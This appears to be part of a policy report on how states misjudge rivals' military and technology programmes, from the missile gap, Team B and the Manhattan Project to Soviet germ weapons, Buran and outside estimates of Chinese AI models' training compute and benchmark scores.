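If the search covers little ground and q is 0.9, the probability falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the search is thorough and q is 0.1, it falls to 9 per cent. A search that finds nothing cannot raise the probability. In early 1960 the Air Force could reasonably argue that the searches had proved little, but not that they supported its view. Later that year it nevertheless raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700, while the Army and Navy cut theirs.

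A lack of visible activity can be evidence of concealment when a rival with nothing to hide would have shown some. For example, if scientists who regularly published on a subject all stop at once, a secret programme becomes more likely. The absence of missile launch sites is not evidence of concealment, because a country without missiles would not have built any.

### What the satellites showed

On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the search seemed to stall. In August, an American Corona satellite returned its first film of the Soviet Union. Bird and Bird say this one mission produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights, though the early pictures were too coarse to settle the matter.

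Two other pieces of information came from inside the Soviet programme. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed many officials and staff. Moscow reported only that the commander of its rocket forces had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed unusual flights into the test range and slowly pieced together what had happened. The accident suggested that the Soviets were developing a second generation of missiles, and so had a reason not to build many of the first. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous programme that hardly existed.

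The agencies did not take his word for it, and in June 1961 they still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. They admitted that they could not tell whether they were failing to find sites because coverage was poor or because the Soviets had built very few. The photographs of that summer settled the question. According to the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the 21 September estimate that ended belief in the missile gap, analysts had learned that deployed launch sites closely resembled those on the test range, so they knew what to look for. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected locations were empty, but two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had suspected.

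The table follows the estimates for mid-1961. The figures for August 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current strength) | 10–25 (current strength) | about 50 |
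| Later analysis | 4 | | |

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the true balance in 1961 as 40 American missiles to 4 Soviet ones. Parkinson and Potter confirm the Soviet figure, but count launchers rather than missiles, and analysts arrived at that number only in later years. The September figure was higher because its upper end allowed for sites the satellites might have missed. The American figure of 40 has less support. Bird and Bird agree that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably by 1959, but give no count.

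The Soviet leaders had decided, probably in about 1958, to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs. The missile was huge and needed fuel so cold that it could not stay in the tanks for long. The Americans did not know of this decision and took the continuing tests as a sign that deployment would follow. Most of the Soviet Union's actual missile strength was aimed at Europe, where the September estimate placed most of the 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles.

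By then the United States had acted on its belief in a missile gap. Bird and Bird write that the events of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the United States had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. If it had only 40 in 1961, nearly all of them came after the agencies had corrected their mistake. The belief may have started programmes that then had enough support to continue without it, but we can't tell from these dates how much of the later force it explains.

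Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of private information in their model. The example fits awkwardly, because the reckless states in the model's private-information case really are weak, whereas the United States was ahead and believed it was behind. The model also requires states to know the true range of a rival's possible strength, and the Americans did not. In February 1960, even the lowest forecast by any American agency for mid-1961 was far above the number of missiles the Soviets turned out to have.

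### The price of a low estimate

Analysts have good reason to overestimate if their superiors punish them more for missing a threat than for inventing one. Suppose that each missile by which an estimate falls short costs the analyst an amount a, and each missile by which it is too high costs b. Raising the estimate by one missile saves a if the true number is higher, and costs b if it is not. The analyst does best to choose the figure at which

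probability that the true number is no higher = a/(a + b).

If the penalties for guessing too high and too low are equal, the analyst reports the middle of the range. If any number of missiles from 0 to 200 is equally likely and guessing too low is penalised three times as heavily as guessing too high, the best estimate is 150 instead of 100. If better intelligence then narrows the range to between 50 and 150, the middle is still 100, but the best estimate drops to 125. An analyst who knows less therefore exaggerates more, even when the analyst is honest about the odds and the penalties have not changed.

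The record suggests that the penalties were unequal. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had failed to foresee the first Soviet atomic bomb, and it ceased to exist in late 1950. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that this failure was the foremost specific complaint against it, though the office had many other enemies. Dulles faced a hostile Senate hearing for presenting lower figures that were still far too high. Proctor was the main drafter of the February 1960 estimate, which was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961, and he went on to run the CIA's whole analytical directorate. (He also led the task force that helped to correct the mistake, so his promotion is hardly proof that exaggeration paid.)

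The armed services had a more direct interest in the estimates, which affected their shares of the defence budget. Before 1961 they were also responsible for most intelligence on foreign forces. Bird and Bird observe that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, came much closer to the truth. They had no secret source that explains their accuracy. They may simply have favoured low numbers because these suited their interests, and in this case the low numbers were right.

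### Team B and the missing submarine hunters

By the mid-1970s some critics thought that the American agencies had overcorrected. In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence, George Bush, invited a group of outsiders, known as Team B, to review the evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA has since declassified, explains that the organisers deliberately chose members known to "take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. The team had at most twelve weeks to find out whether it could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed.

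Team B's main charge was mirror-imaging. It accused the agencies of assuming that Soviet leaders, like most American officials, saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, useful only as a threat. The team thought the agencies relied too heavily on what satellites and other technical means could measure, and neglected what Soviet leaders wrote and said about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

Team B then turned to American missile submarines, which were valuable because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. In 1975 the agencies had judged that the navy had "little potential" for doing so within ten years. Team B assumed that destroying these submarines was among Moscow's highest priorities. It added that the Soviets had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on ways of detecting submarines without sound, for example by their magnetism or their wakes. After so much effort, the team wrote,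 "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing.

Team B had no evidence of a deployed system, and it reasoned that a hidden system would explain why. But there would also be no system to see if the research had not worked. By Bayes's rule, seeing no system should have lowered Team B's estimate of the probability of Soviet success, or at most left it unchanged. Team B's argument is weak whether or not the Soviet navy had a system at the time. Team B concluded that it could not forecast the chance of Soviet success with any assurance, but was certain that the chance was not zero. The agencies had not put it at zero either, and almost any threat has a chance above zero.

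Team B had reason to question the agencies' confidence. The United States had done little work on detecting submarines without sound, so its analysts were poorly placed to judge Soviet progress. Parallel tracks create this difficulty. The agencies may have tended to assume that methods their own side thought unpromising would fail, whereas Team B assumed that heavy spending must have produced something. Neither knew enough to support a firm answer.

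Team B also engaged in mirror-imaging. The agencies expected the Backfire, a Soviet bomber, to be used mainly against Europe and China, but Team B suspected that the Soviets planned to attack the United States with it. The team conceded that the Soviets had no sizeable fleet of tanker aircraft and had practised little refuelling. It based its suspicion on the bomber's ability to refuel in flight and on American plans to use the FB-111, which also had a short range, against Soviet targets.

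The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* found that an outside review was legitimate and that Team B made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it objected that the group on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion, and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to the current one. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the exercise, arguing that mirror-imaging and some of the other faults Team B identified still distort American assessments of adversaries.

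### The bomb that came early

A country that knows little about a rival's programme may underestimate its progress rather than exaggerate it. The United States had very little information about the Soviet atomic bomb project, and relations between the two countries were getting worse, but it expected the bomb later than it came. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor predicted a bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* records that by July 1948 the CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. The agency repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their bomb. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

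Steury blames this partly on the use of American experience as a yardstick. The Soviets had advantages that the Manhattan Project had lacked, including stolen secrets, published American information, captured German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work. In June 1947 the analysts assumed, in what they called a worst case, that Soviet progress would match the American pace, which gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. Even this estimate was too optimistic, because it relied on mirror-imaging.

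The analysts also trusted the wrong evidence. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium ore. But a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while American producers made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity helps to extract uranium metal from its ore, and nobody knew of a use for so much of it outside a nuclear programme. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that their estimate of ore reserves was too low to support such a programme, but they did not revise it. The Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had not found.

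The atomic analysts saw signs of a finished Soviet plant for extracting plutonium, but explained them away by analogy with their own country's history. An estimate from mid-1949, published by the National Security Archive, suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. Team B made the opposite mistake with submarines when it treated a lack of evidence as a possible sign of success. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes another American shock in August 1953, when the Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb.

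### Whether ignorance makes rivals look stronger

These cases do not support the claim that ignorance by itself makes a rival look stronger. The Americans knew little about the Soviet bomb or Soviet missiles, but they underestimated the bomb programme and overestimated the missile programme. Sometimes they made both mistakes at once. Team B noted that in 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet force of medium bombers and tankers to fall from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but there were still 650 in 1976. The same agencies expected new medium-range missiles to appear sooner than they did.

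When evidence about a rival's programme is scarce, it fits many answers, and people's fears, interests and assumptions decide which one they choose. In the late 1950s public alarm, Khrushchev's boasts and the Air Force's interests all favoured high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but none specifically about the Soviet atomic project. Its analysts compared that project with the American one and saw mainly what it lacked. Secrecy is therefore likely to make a rival look stronger if a government already fears it, but may make it look weaker if the government regards it as backward.

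A few famous mistakes by one country are not enough to establish whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Historians write much more about estimates that went badly wrong than about those that were roughly right. The wartime fear of a German bomb is another case of overestimation, but counting cases chosen this way would prove little.

American analysts were overconfident in both of the main failures. In 1949 and again in 1960, the truth lay outside the range they thought possible. Further work did not help until new evidence arrived. Between 1946 and 1948, for example, the atomic forecasts became more precise but moved further from the true date. A government that admits it does not know where its rival stands can at least prepare for several possibilities.

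## From a supposed threat to riskier and more military choices

A wrong estimate of a rival does harm only when somebody acts on it. It is unclear whether the mistaken belief in a missile gap caused the American build-up, since the United States seems to have built most of its missiles after correcting the mistake. The American atomic bomb, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the Soviet space shuttle show more clearly how a belief about a rival leads to a decision. They also show what happens when the belief turns out to be wrong, because the reasons for continuing these programmes often differed from the reasons for starting them.

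### The fear of a German bomb

The scientists who began the Allied bomb programmes feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In February 1940 two exiled physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of the rare isotope uranium-235. They wrote a secret memorandum urging the British government to start production quickly. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes their reasoning that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. Frisch later said that the idea of the bomb was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

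This was sensible projection, because the basic physics was in the scientific journals. The two sides were still on a shared technology path, and a competent German could follow the same argument. German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission in April 1939 and immediately set up a project in the war office. By July 1940 German physicists had worked out that the element now called plutonium could fuel a bomb. By April 1942 their experimental reactor was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans achieved the same. Ord argues that Germany could also have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

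The German effort then stalled. Its physicists had mismeasured the properties of graphite and so depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The German prototype reactor had an accident, the physicists never made the case for a large programme, and in 1942 the government gave the work a lower priority. The project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

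The large American effort began in September of the same year. The supposed German threat had given the Americans a reason to want a bomb, but they committed themselves only when they thought they could build one. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard had warned President Roosevelt about Germany in August 1939, yet the United States spent only about $15 million on atomic work over the next three years. It spent about $1.8 billion in the three years after that, once the evidence that a bomb would work had improved. British scientists had set out the case in the MAUD report in July 1941, but the head of the American committee filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded, and helped persuade Washington to act.

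Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States did so little spying on the German nuclear project before the Normandy landings in 1944, although they were worried enough to keep attacking the heavy water plant.

### Poisons and a burning sky

This ignorance led directly to one small piece of American research. In late 1942, after the first American reactor started working, scientists realised that its radioactive products could be used to poison an enemy. They suspected, correctly, that Germany might have started its atomic work sooner. They also feared, wrongly, that it might have had a working reactor for years and could be storing material to contaminate Allied food. By the middle of 1943, some of the foremost atomic scientists were frightened enough to begin theoretical work on such weapons. They studied which isotopes were easy to produce, highly radioactive and readily absorbed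 by human organs, and how best to distribute them. The Americans stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to take this route, so their beliefs about Germany clearly influenced the work.

It is less clear whether the German threat made the project's leaders more willing to take its most famous risk, that of igniting the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller first raised the fear that the heat of an explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group Teller was in, took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled his reaction as "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

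The group did the calculations at once. According to Ord, these convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible, and that it had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious. Ord's account is hard to reconcile with the lingering worry that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, but nobody skipped the check to save time.

Wartime secrecy made the check less reliable. No outside scientist could review the calculations, and the people who made them wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord doubts that the check was good enough when an error could have ended humanity. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when scientists at Los Alamos assumed that one isotope of lithium would add nothing to the explosion and got three times the force they had predicted. They made this mistake even though they knew more about fusion than during the war and had spent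 much longer on the calculation. He suggests that even in wartime the project could have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently, and another to make the best case for stopping.

German scientists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Each side was secretly considering a danger that would have killed people on both sides, and neither could check the other's work.

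### Why the Americans carried on

The American Alsos mission followed the Allied armies into Europe to investigate the German project. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its agents found physicists' papers indicating that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the Americans tested their first bomb in July, so they cannot have accepted whatever risk remained in that test in order to beat Germany. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the haste partly to uncertainty about Germany, but they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

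By then there were other reasons for wanting a bomb. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the bomb might make an invasion unnecessary. It might also end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a larger part in the peace, and impress Moscow in the bargaining over Europe. Another reason was the money already spent. The United States spent 51 per cent of the programme's total cost in 1944 alone. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls justifying the expense a terrible reason for dropping the bomb, but suspects it may have played some part in the decision.

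The scientists who had joined the project out of fear of Germany did not control what happened to it. Roosevelt had given nuclear policy to a small political committee, and his adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to suggest policy. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan an informed chance to surrender and to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached him, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, fired many of the signers.

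Fear of a German bomb was therefore a major reason for starting the programme but had little to do with finishing it. Ord considers the race a reasonable response to what the Allies knew, because a German monopoly would have been so dangerous. He adds that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, and that the scientists' work, passed on by spies, considerably sped up the Soviet bomb. He thinks some scientists might have stopped if they had learned that Germany had given up in 1942, but this doesn't show that the government would have stopped too.

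### Germ weapons without a rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Soviet biologists, like the scientists of the Manhattan Project, put performance ahead of safety because they feared their rival would catch up. For this claim, they cite Ord's study, which is about the atomic bomb. Specialists on the Soviet programme give a more complicated account.

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, observes that no other country had one at the time and that Germany was not then an enemy. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces its origins to Russia's recent experience of typhus and gas warfare. Between 1918 and 1922 there were 20 to 30 million cases of typhus in Soviet territory, and about a tenth of the victims died. German gas attacks on Russian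 troops had also made the new government keen to have chemical weapons, and the army's chemical agency set up the first germ laboratory.

The danger to the public was clear early on. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the army's institute, caught plague during a vaccine experiment without realising it. He travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin then moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres from the capital and let it continue its work.

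The supposed American threat became a factor much later. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. A few months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits such weapons. One possible explanation is that Soviet leaders thought Nixon was lying and that the Americans had merely hidden their programme.

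From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. According to Leitenberg, after November 1969 they used a double agent to send messages claiming that a secret offensive programme had survived. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of the year.

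It is uncertain whether the lie had any effect. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. He adds that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme, and that the deception does not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. But those papers date from at least fourteen years after the decision, when officials were discussing what to do with the programme and had little reason to revisit its origins. The interviews have limits too, because even managers in the programme's civilian branch lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made such choices, as Zilinskas points out. The documents from the time are still secret.

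In 2012 the same two specialists had given the deception more weight. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they wrote in a joint history that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. The two judgements are compatible, since a government already set on breaking the treaty could still have made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were too.

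Other facts suggest that the leadership was not simply responding to a hidden American arsenal. The Soviet sprayers and bomblets were for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. Nearly all Soviet lines of research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969. Soviet scientists had learned from American books and carelessly released military reports, so much of what they were matching was a real programme that had since closed.

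Some people within the Soviet Union also wanted the expansion. Zilinskas says Soviet biology was badly behind the West, and its scientists chose to "play the military card" to bring in genetic engineering. According to Leitenberg, a small group of senior members of the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the Military Industrial Commission kept the programme going.

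An accident released airborne anthrax over Sverdlovsk in 1979. Emery-Xu and colleagues date it to April 1982, but Sacramento State's course notes, *Weeks 9 & 10*, give the accepted year. If the American deception increased Soviet anthrax production, it may have helped to cause the accident, but that is conjecture. The accident is firmer evidence of the danger the programme's managers accepted. They were handling an airborne weapon beside a large population, four years after the treaty banning it had come into force.

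The programme then continued after fear of an American one had stopped being plausible. It grew to 40 to 50 facilities, with enough spare capacity to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev knew that the programme existed but denied it, and his own military officials lied to him about it. Boris Yeltsin promised in 1992 to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers in charge, but the officers kept their posts.

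### The shuttle that made no economic sense

The American space shuttle was a public project of a civilian agency, NASA, and Soviet engineers could read about it in the aviation press. NASA said that a reusable vehicle would greatly reduce the cost of reaching orbit, but Soviet researchers correctly calculated that it would not.

They were right, but they misunderstood why the Americans were going ahead. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the main Soviet space research institute, recalled being struck by the scale of the plans. The United States had been launching less than 150 tons a year and now proposed to launch 1,770 tons and bring 820 back. Since the shuttle would save no money, he concluded, it "clearly had a focused military goal". His institute guessed that the Americans meant to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them back to Earth for adjustment.

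A 1976 study by Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, two mathematicians at the Institute of Applied Mathematics, went further and concluded that the shuttle was probably a bomber or a spy plane. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* reports that the Russian researcher Pavel Shubin recently uncovered the study, and The Space Review's *Target Moscow* reconstructs its argument. An ordinary rocket of similar size could lift about three times the payload, because the shuttle's own body made up two thirds of the mass that it put into orbit. The shuttle was also clumsy in orbit. Its only real advantage was that it could steer about 2,000 kilometres to one side during descent, and so return to its base after a single orbit. The US Air Force had asked for this ability and planned to launch shuttles from Vandenberg in California. The two men believed that single-orbit flights from there would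 approach Soviet territory from the south, where there was little early warning. They worked out how the shuttle could dive into the atmosphere, release a nuclear weapon over Moscow and climb out again.

The plan was obviously flawed because the shuttle's cargo doors were on its top and could not open during re-entry. The two men had also relied on a mistranslation that described the Pentagon as the shuttle's main user instead of an important one, and they dismissed the shuttle's scientific missions as cover. They knew a great deal about re-entry, having worked on a similar skipping flight path for Soviet lunar craft. The Soviet Union had tested its own system for attacking from orbit and had no civilian space agency like NASA. Their experience made it easier for them to imagine a military purpose than a civilian agency that had fooled itself about costs.

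This study did not persuade Leonid Brezhnev to build a Soviet shuttle, Buran, although several veterans of the Soviet programme later claimed that it did. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* shows that the leadership approved Buran on 17 February 1976. The first version of the study is dated 26 February, and the institute's director, Mstislav Keldysh, signed it on 24 March. The historian Asif Siddiqi thinks it served to strengthen commitment to a decision already made. The study also benefited the two men who wrote it. Their institute got a larger part in the project, and they took two of the Academy of Sciences' three seats on the council that oversaw it.

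A broader suspicion of the shuttle probably did influence the decision. Soviet analysts had assumed that no government would build a shuttle at a loss without a hidden reason. In its decree of February 1976, the leadership put countering the "likely adversary" in the military use of space first among Buran's aims. It told the Ministry of Defence to set the specifications and asked for a vehicle that could carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the American figures. Six Soviet institutes had reported in June 1974 that such a vehicle made little economic sense for the country, but the government built one at a loss because the Americans had.

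Buran cost the Soviet Union mainly money. It took a significant part of the space budget for about a decade and flew once, without a crew, in 1988. But the suspicion that led to it could have been dangerous in a crisis. Sikharulidze recalled that Keldysh, once convinced by the study, spoke of declaring any shuttle flight over Soviet territory an act of aggression. On the American side, William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, warned in 1978 that Soviet radar operators might confuse a shuttle launched northwards from Florida with a missile attack. Soviet secrecy later left the Americans uncertain too. By 1984 their satellites had photographed two Soviet shuttles at an airfield, but The Space Review notes that the Americans had little information about why Moscow wanted them.

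### Hostility and interest as explanations

A sceptic can explain much of this history without appealing to false beliefs about rivals. Germany was at war with the Allies and did have a bomb project, and the Soviet Union and the United States had good reason to fear each other. All of these programmes also had supporters who stood to gain from them. On this view, governments would have made the same choices whatever their estimate of the rival, and used the estimate as an excuse.

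The sceptic is largely right about why large programmes continue. If beliefs about rivals had driven them, the programmes would have weakened once the evidence stopped supporting those beliefs, but on the whole they did not. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, and the Soviet germ programme continued despite two decades of failure to find an American one.

The objection is weaker on how these programmes begin. It is hard to imagine Frisch and Peierls writing as they did in 1940 without Germany in mind. Hostility is also too general to explain why a state chooses one weapon over another, such as why Soviet leaders wanted Buran, a winged vehicle with almost exactly the shuttle's capacity, or why American physicists spent part of 1943 choosing isotopes for poisoning people. Buran only partly supports this point, because the American shuttle was real and Soviet leaders might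 have copied it for parity even if they had fully understood its purpose.

Self-interest and belief are also partly connected. Soviet biologists could get money for genetic engineering by calling it a military matter, but only because their leaders found a foreign threat credible. The biologists did not have to believe in it themselves.

Only the American study of radioactive poisons stopped when the fear behind it faded, and it was still theoretical and employed few people. The bomb project, by contrast, had more than 125,000 workers at its peak in June 1944, five months before Alsos agents reached the Strasbourg papers. One example proves little, but this one suggests that accurate news about a rival is most likely to change a decision before the programme has factories and a workforce.

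## What a shared technology path lets rivals see

American analysts can now learn a good deal about a Chinese AI model in weeks, whereas analysts in the late 1950s took four years to learn how few missiles the Soviet Union had. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In July the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives the model's scores on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

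CAISI could work this fast because Z.ai had published the model and had built it much like American ones. CAISI's staff could therefore test the model themselves, and they knew how to run it and what its scores meant.

### Papers, weights and people

Technical papers explain how a developer built its model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces Z.ai's series of papers and published models back to 2022. A specialist who has tried similar work can often tell which claims are plausible and which steps were new. But the developer decides what goes into a paper. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai published results on coding but none on cyber attacks or the model's safeguards.

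Outsiders get much better evidence from an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run and test it. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly, then ran tests that Z.ai had not chosen.

Even then, the tester needs to know how to get the best out of a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics unless CAISI used a prompt, published by Z.ai, that specified how the model should lay out its answers. A tester who did not know about the prompt would have underrated the model.

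Testing a model is harder before its weights are published. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before its weights were due to be published. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on a single benchmark, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

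Researchers who have worked in both countries can describe what papers leave out, such as which methods failed and how much of a laboratory's computing power is usually idle. The value of this information is hard to judge because it goes out of date quickly, former employers may forbid people to share it, and a government may distrust the people who understand its rival best.

### Estimating a training run

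An outsider who cannot test a model can still estimate how much computing went into it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, and

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves. It is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

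Suppose a rival trains a model for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, on 10,000 chips. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and the developer achieves 40 per cent of that. The estimate is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is also the figure that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

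The four quantities multiply, and so do their errors. Let an error factor of 2 mean that the true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to twice the estimate. If every error goes the same way, the total error factor is the product of the separate ones. Independent errors partly cancel, and the likely total is then

f = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²)).

The error factors below are invented, but they show how quickly the range widens around the same central estimate.

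| What the outsider knows | Chips | Peak speed | Utilisation | Time | Likely range (10²⁵ operations) | Range if all errors align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar chip, roughly known number | 1.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.4–3.0 | 1.1–3.9 |
| Unfamiliar chip, roughly known number | 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.9–4.9 | 0.5–9.3 |
| Unfamiliar chip, uncertain number | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5–8.2 | 0.2–23 |

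When a rival uses an unfamiliar chip, an outsider knows neither the chip's peak speed nor how well the rival's software uses it, and each unknown adds error. The central estimate is the same in all three rows, but a government that plans for the worst case would assume a training run of 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in the first row and 23 × 10²⁵ in the last. Its assumption would grow about sixfold without any new evidence that the rival had done more.

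Satellite pictures of data centres can narrow estimates of how many chips a rival is running. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with a 15-megawatt supply can run at most 10,000 of them. This calculation depends on knowing which chip the site uses, since a rival's own design may need more or less power. The pictures also do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

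Papers offer another way to reach the same number. Training a model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Z.ai wrote that it had trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens but did not give the size of the largest one. Epoch AI took an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters and calculated

6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

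If the model had half as many parameters, the true figure would be half as large. An open-weight model's published files show how many parameters it has, but using that number correctly takes some knowledge of the methods. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them at a time. Putting the larger number into the formula would overestimate its training compute almost elevenfold.

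Outsiders know more about how some Chinese models were trained than about the leading American ones. In its data for May 2026, Epoch AI marks its compute figure for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 as "confident" and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as "speculative". It has no figure for the newer GPT-5.5.

Compute is a poor guide to capability when methods are improving quickly. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out six months later, used about a ninetieth as much compute by Epoch's estimate, and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of overall capability. An analyst who ranked the two by compute would have wrongly put Grok 4 first.

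### What the tests have found

Common benchmarks let an evaluator compare models from both countries on one scale. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them according to their results. Two were not public, which made it hard for any developer to train a model on their questions.

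CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists devised for school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

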